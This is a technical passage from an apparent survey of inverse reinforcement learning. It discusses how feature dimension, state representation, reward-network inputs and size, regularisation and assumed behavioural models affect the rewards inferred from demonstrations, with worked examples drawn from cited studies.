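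The logarithm comes from requiring all k estimates to be accurate at the same time. The factor k in front arises because the algorithm needs a small Euclidean distance between the true and estimated feature expectations, and k errors of size t give a distance of t√k. Each error must therefore be √k times smaller, which takes k times as much data.

Maximum-entropy IRL can avoid the factor k. An error in the estimated feature expectations changes its log-likelihood by at most the largest single error times the sum of the absolute weights. If that sum has a fixed limit, only the largest error matters, and the data requirement grows only logarithmically with k. Arora and Doshi accordingly describe in their survey a data requirement that grows linearly with the number of features for feature-matching methods and logarithmically for maximum entropy. With δ = 0.05, going from 32 features to 256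 multiplies the requirement by about 10 for feature matching and 1.3 for maximum entropy.

The logarithmic rule is less reassuring for learned embeddings, which may spread one property over many coordinates. A weight of 3 on a single feature can become 256 weights of 3/16, whose absolute values sum to 48 instead of 3. To keep the same accuracy, each estimate must then be 16 times more precise. If the coordinates have the same range as before, this takes 256 times as much data, so the amount of data needed again grows in proportion to k. Both rules also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and neither bounds the distance between the learned reward and the true one.

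### Extra state variables on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues ran into problems with redundant variables when they taught features to a seven-joint robot arm. A full description of the arm and two nearby objects has 97 numbers: 7 joint angles, 27 coordinates for the positions of joints and objects, and 63 entries for joint orientations. Networks trained on all 97 often relied on accidental correlations, and the features they learned generalised poorly to new states.

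The researchers cut the description to 36 numbers, with 27 for the coordinates and 9 for the orientation of the robot's hand. This was still too many, because the error fell for every feature and every amount of training data when they trained each feature on only positions or only orientation, whichever was relevant. The extra variables most harmed the feature that measured closeness to a person, with more weight on the space in front of them, and the feature that measured closeness to a laptop that stood in a different place at test time.

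In another test, the arm had to learn to avoid two objects and, to a lesser extent, the space between them. With the 27 coordinates, the network learned roughly where the objects were. With only the 9 coordinates of the hand and the two objects, it also learned the finer shape of the feature. This comparison is based on pictures of one learned feature, so it is weaker evidence than the error measurements.

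The 7 joint angles and 6 object coordinates determine all the other numbers, but learning improved significantly when the researchers also supplied the positions and orientations calculated from the angles. A network that receives only angles has to learn the arm's geometry before it can learn a distance to the laptop. A redundant variable can therefore help if it makes the reward simpler to express.

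In a second set of experiments, Bobu and colleagues measured the error in whole rewards rather than individual features. They could do this because they had chosen the true reward themselves. They rescaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 over 10,000 test states and calculated its mean squared error. One method learned the features first and then used demonstrations to find their weights. The other, deep maximum-entropy IRL, learned a reward network directly from the 27 coordinates.

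Deep IRL eventually recovered a reward that depended only on distance from the table. For rewards that combined two or three features, the method that learned features first came closer to the true reward. Rescaling removes differences in scale and offset but not those due to potential shaping, so some of the measured error might not affect behaviour.

The advantage depended on the quality of the features. Twelve people who were new to the method taught features in a simulator, using a mouse instead of moving the real arm. Their features still led to a better reward than deep IRL when the robot already had two features and needed only one more, but the method had no reliable advantage when the whole reward had to come from taught features. Deep IRL had better data in this comparison because its demonstrations came from an expert using the physical robot.

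### Changing the structure of a state description

If extra detail can hurt, a designer can try to remove only the irrelevant detail. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in five text environments, including household tasks, simple science experiments and online shopping. They used a language model to rewrite what the agent observes, then calculated a reward from the similarity between the current state and the goal. The experiment measures how the state description affects a reward, but it is not IRL because the reward does not come from demonstrations.

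They used a form of EPIC distance, which measures how much two rewards differ. Here it equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and true rewards. It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

| State description | Average EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.57 |
| Text summary of the state | 0.43 |
| Separate description of each object | 0.35 |
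| Each object with its attributes listed separately | 0.30 |

For a single trajectory, distances of 0.57 and 0.30 correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.82. Shen and colleagues attribute the last improvement to separating properties that a single vector mixes. If one vector stands for "blue mug on the table", the colour interferes with tracking a change in location. With separate attributes, the system can compare the mug's location directly with the goal location.

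The text encoder also mattered. The researchers measured how often each encoder placed a state description closer to a paraphrase than to a contradiction. On the same object–attribute descriptions, an encoder that did so in only 67% of cases gave an EPIC distance of 0.45, compared with about 0.30 for one that did so more often. Structuring the descriptions did not make up for an encoder's failure to separate opposite states.

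The four descriptions differ in content and in how the system matches them to the goal, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dimension. The "true" reward rises in equal steps along an expert's successful trajectory, so it measures progress and would not show whether the expert disliked some of the steps.

Shen and colleagues also found that an agent's success rate on household tasks rose from 34% to 56% when it used the final version of the reward to rank possible actions. Because this test compares an agent that has the reward with one that does not, it does not measure how much each improvement in the state description contributed to better planning.

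### Larger embeddings when people disagree

More dimensions can also reveal a conflict that a smaller embedding hides. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study reward models fitted to comparisons from many people. Suppose that two thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each majority requires a reward difference of log 2, so the differences around the circle would add up to 3 log 2. For any single reward they must add up to zero, so no single reward can fit all three majorities.

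Suppose two bits describe each response, with response 1 as (1, 0), response 2 as (0, 1) and response 3 as (1, 1). An embedding that keeps only the first bit represents responses 1 and 3 identically. One of them beats response 2 two thirds of the time and the other one third, so on average they beat it half the time. A constant reward fits these averages perfectly. Adding the second bit separates all three responses and reveals the cycle, but by symmetry the best-fitting reward is still constant.

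Dong and colleagues prove a general formula for this effect:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The excess loss is how much worse the reward model predicts preferences than a model given every pooled probability. It is the sum of the embedding loss, which comes from averaging over responses with the same embedding, and the agreement cost, which comes from the remaining gap between those averages and the probabilities that the reward implies. If the pairs in the example are random draws, the excess loss is 0.038 under both embeddings, but it is all embedding loss with one bit and all agreement cost with two.

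Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss. One part measures the error from merging responses, and the other measures how often three random responses form a cycle with clear majorities. If each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of the smaller ones, adding dimensions cannot raise the first part or lower the minimum of the second. They conclude that the best dimension depends on the dataset and may be an intermediate one.

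This conclusion does not follow from the formula alone. If the larger embedding contains the smaller one, a reward network can ignore the extra coordinates and reproduce any reward available with the smaller embedding. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, the lowest achievable loss therefore cannot rise. In the example, adding the second bit reduces the lower bound from 0.037 to 0.012, but the actual loss stays at 0.038, so a change in the bound does not reliably indicate a change in the loss.

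The researchers measured both terms on synthetic data and on three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers. As the dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. When the embeddings are nested, as in the synthetic test, such a minimum must come from the fitting procedure or from limits on the reward. Some of the tests used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In those tests, the researchers held the trained model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of merged responses instead of refitting the reward at each dimension.

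The measurements show how well a reward predicts preferences, but not how much the rewards at different dimensions differ or how policies trained on them would behave. The decomposition still helps diagnose the loss. If most of the loss is agreement cost, a richer embedding will not remove it, because the people in the data want different things. The same could happen in IRL when a designer pools demonstrations from people with different aims. Sorting the demonstrators first, as Mone and colleagues do, addresses the cause more directly, if the sorting is correct.

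### What dimension sweeps measure

Few IRL studies directly vary the embedding dimension and refit the reward at each one. The closest example is a small experiment in which Bobu and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to fit rewards that were linear in 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 random features. Each feature was the output of an untrained neural network with frozen weights. They measured the error of the learned reward itself.

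Adding random features reduced the error when the true reward depended on one simple feature, although never below that of deep IRL. It did not help when the reward depended on two or three features. This probably reflects the poor quality of the random features more than their number, since ten random functions of the robot's state are unlikely to combine into something like distance from a laptop. Varying the size of trained embeddings could give a different result.

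*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) varied the size of the physical system instead, by adding links to a simulated robot arm, with two state dimensions for each link. The learned reward, measured by "reward loss", did not get appreciably worse. In another test on the arm, the algorithms received only the position of its tip, and no weighted sum of those features could express the true reward. Only a nonlinear version of the algorithm succeeded. A small set of features can therefore be enough if it contains the necessary information and the reward function is flexible enough to use it.

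Other sweeps come from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and researchers measure performance. *iQRL* (2024) reports that performance was largely insensitive to the embedding dimension in four simulated control tasks, with three random seeds. Dimensions that were too small hurt performance in harder tasks, such as making a humanoid walk. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) trains an embedding to reflect the smallest number of actions needed to get from one state to another. It compares the result with the true distances in one small environment, and doesn't measure reward or policy. Accuracy levelled off after about 10 dimensions, with slight gains beyond that. Ten dimensions may be enough to represent distances there, but a reward could depend on something unrelated to distance.

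*BFM-Zero* (2025) gives a clearer example of a large dimension hurting performance. It controls humanoid robots using a latent vector that selects the behaviour. For a new task, it converts a given reward into one of these vectors, the reverse of inferring a reward from behaviour. The researchers tried seven dimensions from 32 to 1,024, with two random seeds. Performance was similar from 256 upwards, except that the 1,024-dimensional model did worse on tasks specified by a reward.

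They then searched for better vectors by repeatedly sampling candidates and keeping the most successful ones. After this search, the 1,024-dimensional model matched or beat the 32- and 256-dimensional models on the selected tasks. The larger space already contained good behaviours, but the method for choosing a vector from the reward had failed to find them. Without the search, the drop in performance could have looked like a limit on what the larger model could represent.

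The inferred reward can change with the embedding dimension even when performance stays flat. Suppose every route in the cup-carrying robot's training environment keeps the cup at the same height, h. Policies trained on 0.1x and on 0.1x − 3h would then be identical, although the first reward omits the variable that matters most. In a new room, the robot might be able to move 5 metres further in the preferred direction by lifting the cup half a metre. This would raise the first reward by 0.5 but lower the full reward by 1.

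The robot-arm experiments contain a milder case. When Bobu and colleagues built rewards from scratch, the learned rewards differed significantly in accuracy between the two methods. The planned trajectories for the same three tasks differed significantly only after the researchers left out the task with a single simple feature. The two comparisons used different amounts of data, so they are not perfectly matched, but the difference between the methods was clearer in the rewards than in the trajectories.

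### Selecting features automatically

A designer can start with many candidate variables and let an algorithm select a few, rather than choosing a single dimension in advance. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) does this for robots with high-dimensional states. It builds a compact reward with an explicit formula from the selected state features, then trains new policies on that reward from scratch. The policies closely matched the expert's behaviour, but this is only indirect evidence about the reward.

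A formula with a few named variables shows which variables the reward can use, unlike a vector of 256 unnamed numbers. But the choice of those variables can be arbitrary without appearing so. If h and c are equal throughout the demonstrations, a selection algorithm may keep c and discard h, and the formula will not show that h would have worked just as well. A selection rule based only on how much each variable varies could also drop the cup's height, as PCA did.

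Repeating the selection on random resamples of the demonstrations gives some indication of how reliable it is. If some runs select h and others select c, the data probably cannot distinguish them. If every run selects the same variable, the choice is stable, but a fixed tie-breaking rule could still be the cause. A stronger test would collect demonstrations in which h and c differ.

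## The reward network: inputs, form, size and regularisation

Two designers who start from the same embedding and demonstrations can still obtain different rewards if they give the reward network different inputs, make it a different size, regularise it differently or compute the reward from its output differently.

### What the inputs allow the reward to express

A reward on states, r(s), gives every action in a state the same immediate reward. A reward on states and actions, r(s, a), can also represent a dislike of hard braking. A reward on transitions, r(s, a, s′), can distinguish between the outcomes of one action, such as a parking manoeuvre succeeding or ending in a scrape. In the earlier environment with 10 states and 5 actions, where the policy supplies 40 independent numbers, these forms have 10, 50 and up to 500 numbers to fit. The two larger forms therefore always allow rewards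 that fit the behaviour without describing what the agent seeks.

Suppose an agent moves between a hall and a kitchen by pressing buttons. Whichever room it is in, pressing button 1 puts it in the kitchen for the next step, and pressing button 2 puts it in the hall. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it starts in the kitchen and 0 for each step it starts in the hall. With a discount factor of 0.9, a soft-optimal agent in either room presses button 1 on 71% of steps.

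A reward on states and actions can explain this behaviour perfectly as a preference for button 1. It gives −0.34 for each press of button 1 and −1.24 for each press of button 2, which are the logs of the two probabilities. If someone swaps the wires so that button 1 leads to the hall, an agent retrained on this reward still presses button 1 71% of the time, while an agent retrained on the true reward switches to button 2.

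### How adversarial IRL separates reward from shaping

The simple form of adversarial IRL returns exactly this kind of reward, because its learned function f converges to log π. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a second form to avoid the problem. It keeps the discriminator's formula, D = exp f / (exp f + π), but makes f depend on the next state and builds it from two functions:

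f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms of f have the form of potential shaping with potential h. In each iteration, the algorithm collects trajectories from the current policy, trains g and h together to distinguish those trajectories from the demonstrations, and updates the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. After training, the designer keeps g as the learned reward and discards h.

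In the two-room example, f converges to −0.34 for every move that ends in the kitchen and −1.24 for every move that ends in the hall. The two moves that start in the hall share g(hall) and h(hall), so the gap of 0.9 between their f values must equal 0.9 × (h(kitchen) − h(hall)), and h is therefore 1 higher in the kitchen. The two moves that end in the kitchen have the same f whichever room they start in, so g − h must be the same in both rooms. Therefore g is also 1 higher in the kitchen, which is the true difference in reward.

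This argument would fail if g also received the action, because the discriminator could then fit the data just as well with h equal to zero everywhere and g equal to f.

### When the split recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant, under five conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
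- The function g receives only the state.
- The environment is deterministic.
- A series of one-step links connects all the states, the same condition that Cao and colleagues use.
- The discriminator reaches its optimum.

The fourth condition holds in the two-room example because the agent can reach both rooms from either one. More generally, Fu and colleagues note that the condition holds if the agent can travel between all the states and has an action for staying put in each one.

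"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" calls a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition rule in some set. It proves that a reward disentangled for all transition rules must depend only on the state. The proof uses a three-state example in which two actions swap their effects. The result supports state-only rewards when the demonstrator cares only about states, but a designer can rarely check whether the demonstrator does.

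Fu and colleagues state a related theorem for random transitions, but the links are not sufficient when transitions are random. Suppose there are three rooms, X, Y and Z. From any of them, button 1 leads to X, and button 2 leads to Y or Z with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward of Y and subtracting 1 from that of Z changes neither the average outcome of button 2 nor the policy. The behaviour therefore does not determine the rooms' rewards even up to a constant, although all three rooms are linked. Adding a button that always led to Y would reveal the difference.

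This failure depends on a coincidence in the transition probabilities, which is less likely when an agent has many actions with varied outcomes. Two later papers also study when these rewards transfer to new environments. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes an algebraic approach, and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses random matrix theory.

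### Tests in changed environments

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward, while the state–action version learned a shaped one. A state-only reward could contain a shaping term only if all four actions led to the same average potential from every state. This condition gives 48 equations in 16 unknowns, so the random transitions left almost no room for such a term. When new policies were trained under new transition probabilities, those using the state-only reward behaved optimally, but those using the state–action reward did only slightly better than random actions.

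In the next experiment, the wall in a small maze moved between training and testing. Only agents trained on a state-only reward from adversarial IRL reached the goal consistently. The state–action rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

In a third test, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it had to turn to face forwards and crawl. Policies trained on the state-only reward scored 130 on average over five runs, compared with 316 for policies trained on the true reward. A policy copied directly from the original robot scored −59. GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, scored between −45 and −43 whether or not its reward was state-only. Restricting the inputs therefore did not help GAN-GCL, which failed to learn a good reward either way.

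The comparison with GAN-GCL also changes the form of the reward, because in the robot tasks g was linear and GAN-GCL used a two-layer network. Comparing state-only and state–action versions of the same method therefore gives clearer evidence about the effect of the inputs.

Restricting the reward's inputs to the state lowered scores when the environment stayed the same. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the score fell from 1,840 with a state–action reward to 892 with a state-only one. The expert scored 1,811. The drops on three other tasks were much smaller. A designer who looked only at these scores would choose the state–action reward, although it failed the transfer tests.

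### A sweep of more than fifty choices

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) appears to be the largest study of design choices in this family of methods. It covers more than 50 choices and over 500,000 trained agents on 10 tasks. In five tasks, simulated robots had to walk or run. In the other five, a robot hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail, and two of those five used human demonstrations.

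They drew each setting independently at random. For each option, such as a particular regulariser, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores. This estimates the score a designer could reach with that option after trying about 13 random combinations of the other settings. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the expert.

The scores measure the policy's return under the environment's own reward, averaged over training. They do not measure how far the learned rewards differed from the true ones or from each other. Adding the shaping term h to the discriminator barely changed the scores, but separating shaping from reward was the purpose of Fu and colleagues' method. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that the term was meant for recovering transferable rewards, which their study did not test.

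**Observation normalisation** often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm. It rescales each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using either the demonstrations alone or data from the policy in training. Each version helped in some environments and hurt in others. The inputs to the policy, the critic (a network that estimates future reward) and the discriminator were normalised together, so part of the effect may not come from the reward.

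Normalisation could still change the reward considerably. Suppose an expert robot carries a cup at a height that has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If the designer normalises with the demonstrations alone, a learner that holds the cup 30 centimetres above the expert's mean height produces an input of 30. The discriminator can then distinguish the learner from the expert by height alone, and the reward may depend little on anything else.

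The choice of discriminator inputs had a small effect on most tasks. Including actions helped when the demonstrations came from a trained agent, but leaving them out did little harm.

A discriminator with **one hidden layer** gave the best results on every task. The layer's width mattered less, unless it was very small or the demonstrations came from people.

**The reward formula** can bias an agent towards long or short episodes. When the discriminator cannot distinguish the policy from the expert, its output D is 0.5. The original GAIL formula, −log(1 − D), then gives a reward of 0.69 per step, while log D gives −0.69 and the formula from adversarial IRL gives 0. The first formula therefore rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and the second favours ending it early.

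In environments where episodes could end early, the reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives. Adding an absorbing state, a special state that stands for the time after an episode ends, removed this advantage. Much of the apparent imitation had come from a bonus for survival, as with the constant reward that makes Hopper hop.

### Regularisers and the learning rate

The sweep compared several regularisers, which are meant to stop a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. Spectral normalisation limits how fast the output can change with the input, and a gradient penalty encourages a similar limit. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay shrinks the weights.

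Spectral normalisation did best overall, but the other three regularisers were only slightly worse. On the four easiest robots, the discriminator did well without a regulariser. Regularisation mattered more for Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body, and for the robot hand.

The apparent benefit of a regulariser depended on the discriminator's learning rate. Without a regulariser, the best rate was 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy's learning algorithm. The same rate was best with two regularisers that change only the loss. Spectral normalisation, dropout and the other methods that act inside the network were much less sensitive to the learning rate. A researcher who compared regularisers at one ordinary learning rate would exaggerate the benefit of the methods that act inside the network. Orsini and colleagues suspect that very slow learning is itself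 a form of regularisation.

They also found that regularisers interact strongly with observation normalisation in some environments. One possible explanation is the units of the inputs. The robot in the earlier example has the reward 0.1x − 3h, where x and the cup's height h are in metres and have standard deviations of 3 and about 0.32. This reward changes by up to 3 per unit of input when the inputs are in metres, but by slightly less than 1 after they are normalised. A network whose output can change by at most 1 per unit of input can therefore represent the reward exactly with normalised inputs, but not with inputs in metres. With inputs in metres, the limit would reduce the weight on height to about a third of its true value.

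A designer could avoid this by raising the limit. Otherwise, in maximum-entropy IRL, the flattened reward would predict more random behaviour than the demonstrator's.

### Human and synthetic demonstrations

Most of the demonstrations in the sweep came from agents that had trained on the environment's reward. On the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues could compare these with recordings of people, and several conclusions changed:

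| Choice | Synthetic demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Actions as an input | Usually helped | Hurt |
| Discriminator width | Mattered little | Narrower was better |
| Regularisation | Less benefit | More benefit |
| Reward formula | Adversarial IRL's was best | −log(1 − D) was best |

People pause, vary their approach and may base an action on more than the current state. In these recordings, the demonstrators could also end the task whenever they liked, while the learning agent had to continue for exactly 200 steps. The agent might therefore have had to make the same movements at a different speed, which would explain why matching the human actions did not help.

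Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule about human data, as the researchers acknowledge, but the results are a good reason to doubt reward designs tested only on synthetic demonstrations. They matter even more when interpreting the reward, because a discriminator that separates people from robots by their hesitations may give hesitation a high reward even though the people were not trying to hesitate.

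### How large should the reward network be?

Li and Burdick (2017), in *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the learned reward changed as the network grew. They placed objects in a four-dimensional grid of 10,000 cells, and each object gave a positive or negative reward that faded exponentially with distance. The network took each cell's distances to these objects as input. They generated 200,000 trajectories of 10 steps each and calculated the correlation between the learned and true rewards.

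They varied the depth from three to eight layers and, separately, the width of one hidden layer from 10 to 50 units. The correlation rose with capacity, and adding width raised it more than adding depth did.

The experiment favoured large networks because the inputs contained everything the reward depended on, so capacity was the main limit. The data also included two million recorded steps for 10,000 cells, an average of 200 per cell, which made overfitting unlikely. Li and Burdick themselves warn that a larger network may overfit the observed behaviour and generalise badly.

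Their network output the reward plus the discounted value of the state, and they calculated the reward from this using known transition probabilities. A larger network may have helped by representing the value function better, since value depends on the whole layout of the grid. Correlation is also sensitive to potential shaping, so some of the improvement may not affect behaviour.

Evidence from language models is more recent but less direct. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, inferred a reward for each token, a word or piece of a word, from solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written to mathematics and coding problems. They used this reward, along with a reward for correct final answers, to train smaller models. They then replaced the reward model with a smaller one and measured the trained model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

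| Model in training | No learned reward | Smaller reward model | Reward model of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 31.7% | 31.8% (1.5 billion) | 33.5% (3 billion) |
| 4 billion parameters | 38.4% | 38.7% (1.7 billion) | 41.6% (4 billion) |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the smaller reward models still beat training without a learned reward. But the margins are only 0.1 and 0.3 points, so nearly all the benefit disappeared when the reward model shrank. On one benchmark, Minerva Math, though, the smaller reward model led to higher accuracy in both cases.

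These numbers measure policies, so they do not show which steps in a solution the large and small models rewarded differently. The large and small models also learned different things before reward training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward network's size from that of the quality of its representation.

### Reading the reward from the output

Two language models of the same size can generalise differently because of how the designer reads the reward from them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model that share the same starting model, the same preference data and the same Bradley–Terry loss. For a prompt x and a response y, they calculate the reward as follows:

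explicit reward = u · z(x, y)

implicit reward = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

In the explicit model, z is the language model's hidden representation of the prompt and response, and u is a learned vector of weights. The implicit model has no separate reward output. Its reward is a constant β times the log of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability before training. Direct preference optimisation uses this reward.

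Suppose a response is one of four words: "great", "excellent", "bad" or "terrible". The language model initially gives each a probability of one quarter. The training data contain one comparison, in which a person prefers "great" to "bad".

If the hidden representations are 1, 0.9, −1 and −0.9, training the explicit model makes u positive. With u = 0.5, "excellent" receives a reward of 0.45 and "terrible" receives −0.45. Neither word was in the training data, but the model ranks them correctly because their representations resemble those of the words that were.

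Training the implicit model raises the score of "great" and lowers that of "bad". If these scores change by 1 and −1 while those of "excellent" and "terrible" stay the same, the probabilities of "excellent" and "terrible" both fall from 25% to about 20%. With β = 1, their rewards fall to the same value, −0.24, even though "excellent" means almost the same as the preferred word, "great".

Real language models share information between words, so the contrast is less extreme in practice. Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion by analysing how the rewards change during training. The explicit model's updates depend on responses mainly through their hidden representations, while the implicit model's updates depend more on the particular tokens. The explicit model's advantage depends on those representations placing similar meanings close together.

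The tests used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each configuration. The implicit models were less robust when the test responses were paraphrases or translations of the originals, but they did about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. So neither way of reading the reward is better for every kind of change.

Another explanation had been that implicit models struggle because they must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the task of recognising a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a cycle is easy to check but hard to find. On new examples, the implicit model was 99.3% accurate and the explicit one 98.0%, yet the implicit model generated no correct cycles.

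This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the change in a response's probability. A correct answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to three in a billion gains a reward of 1.1β, but the model will still almost never generate it.

These experiments measure how accurately the models rank responses, not which reward is closer to what people value or how a policy trained on each would behave. The mechanism still helps with interpreting a reward. If replacing a word with a synonym lowers the reward, the cause may be the way the designer reads the reward, even if the people who supplied the comparisons were indifferent between the two words.

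### The training objective and overfitting

A reward can also fail on new states because of its training objective. A flexible network can satisfy the maximum-entropy objective by giving high rewards along the demonstrated paths and low rewards everywhere else.

In *BC-IRL* (2023), Szot, Zhang and colleagues showed this with an agent that moves towards the centre of a flat area. Four demonstrations approached the centre from different sides, and the maximum-entropy methods learned an X-shaped reward that followed their paths. An agent that started between the arms of the X received almost the same low reward whichever way it moved.

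Their alternative, BC-IRL, evaluates a reward by the policy it trains. The policy takes one learning step on the current reward, and the algorithm then measures the squared difference between the new policy's actions and the expert's. It calculates how changing the reward would have altered the learning step to reduce this difference, and updates the reward accordingly. Because the learning step uses states that the agent has explored, the reward is also trained beyond the demonstrated paths. In the example, the learned reward was shaped like a bowl centred on the goal.

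The researchers then froze each reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, so lower is better. Guided Cost Learning and exact maximum-entropy IRL use the same objective but calculate it differently, and f-IRL matches the distribution of states that the expert visits.

| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same starting points | New policy, new starting points |
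|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided Cost Learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

With Guided Cost Learning, the original policy reached the goal almost exactly, but a new policy trained on the same reward from the same starting points ended far away. The original policy's success can therefore be misleading. Fu and colleagues suggest a likely cause is that a reward trained alongside a policy may "forget" the signals that guided the policy earlier, and keep only those that matter to the policy's latest behaviour. To reduce this effect, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

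The evidence against the other methods varies in strength. Szot and colleagues used three random seeds, and at the new starting points the standard errors for adversarial IRL (0.78) and exact maximum-entropy IRL (0.62) were larger than the averages. BC-IRL differs much more clearly from the remaining two methods.

A robot-arm task gave stronger evidence against adversarial IRL. Adversarial IRL and BC-IRL both learned from 100 demonstrations of reaching for points inside a 20-centimetre cube, and both succeeded at least 96% of the time there. When the cube grew to 55 centimetres, new policies trained on the BC-IRL reward succeeded 76% of the time, while those trained on the adversarial IRL reward succeeded 34% of the time. The original adversarial IRL policy succeeded 38% of the time in the larger cube without further training, so retraining on its reward brought no benefit.

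Both methods used state-only rewards, so restricting the inputs did not prevent overfitting. The linear g that Fu and colleagues used may have given some protection against overfitting, because a linear function of position cannot form an X. Szot and colleagues used neural networks for all the rewards.

The overfitted adversarial IRL reward still peaked in roughly the right place. When the researchers trained a policy on it for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the policy's squared distance from the goal at the new starting points fell to 0.08, because the agent had eventually found the high rewards at the centre. The reward gave little guidance on how to reach the goal, and a short training run is not enough to tell such a reward from one with the wrong goal.

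A bowl-shaped reward is easier to learn from but is not necessarily a better account of what the demonstrator valued. Someone who cares only about arriving and someone who also values each step closer could produce the same four paths. BC-IRL favours rewards that teach a policy quickly, which may include shaping that does not reflect what the demonstrator valued.

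## Assumed discount, horizon, rationality and dynamics

A person can take a reward of 1 now or walk three steps to a reward of 3. If their discount factor is 0.5, the distant reward is worth 3 × 0.5³ = 0.375 to them, so they take the near one. An observer who assumes optimal choices and a discount factor of 0.9 would conclude that the distant reward is less than 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. The observer underestimates the distant reward because the person is less patient than assumed, and a better reward network would not correct this error.

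Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, a rule for how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. The rule includes a degree of rationality, a discount factor or horizon, and a belief about where each action leads. Designers usually fix all of these before training and fit only the reward, so any error in them distorts the inferred reward.

### Three models of the demonstrator

The optimality model assumes that the demonstrator takes only the best actions. The Boltzmann-rational model allows mistakes, and makes costly ones rarer:

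π(a | s) is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a))

Q* is the value of taking action a and acting optimally from then on, and β sets how consistently the demonstrator picks better actions. The maximum-causal-entropy model, which most of the methods described so far use, has the same form but replaces Q* with the soft value Q, which accounts for randomness in the agent's later actions.

The two noisy models make different predictions when one action leaves more options open. In the earlier example, two of the three routes shared an opening stretch. Suppose the separate route is now better than the other two by 0.3. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes it 57% of the time. A maximum-causal-entropy driver takes it 40% of the time, because the shared opening leads to two acceptable routes.

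People don't fit any of these models exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to evidence that people discount hyperbolically (steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones) and are often sensitive to risk. Learning the behavioural model from the same data as the reward does not easily solve this problem. Skalse and Abate cite a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that an algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of behavioural model and reward will always have degenerate solutions available.

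### When a wrong model still gives an equivalent reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify which errors in the behavioural model are harmless, assuming unlimited data. They use two standards for whether the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. The weaker standard requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

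Their main tool is a test of whether an error in the assumed model is harmless. If a demonstrator with reward R behaves exactly as the model would with some other reward R′, the algorithm will infer R′ or a reward that produces the same behaviour under the model. The error is harmless if R′ is equivalent to R, and this has to hold for every reward the demonstrator might have.

| Assumed model | Demonstrators for whom the optimal policies come out right | Demonstrators for whom the ranking of all policies comes out right |
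|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only those who fit the model exactly | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any who sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some others, with no simple description | Maximum causal entropy, with any amount of randomness |

An error in β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. An observer who assumes β = 1 for a demonstrator with β = 2 infers a reward twice as large, which ranks every policy in the same order.

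The reward inferred under the Boltzmann-rational model also has the right optimal policies when a driver is careful on motorways and careless in car parks, as long as the best action is always the most common one. It may rank other policies wrongly, because the model represents carelessness as a weaker preference. The optimality model is not robust to this carelessness, because it assumes that every slip is intended.

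All these guarantees require the observer to have the right discount factor and transition probabilities.

### Wrong discount factors

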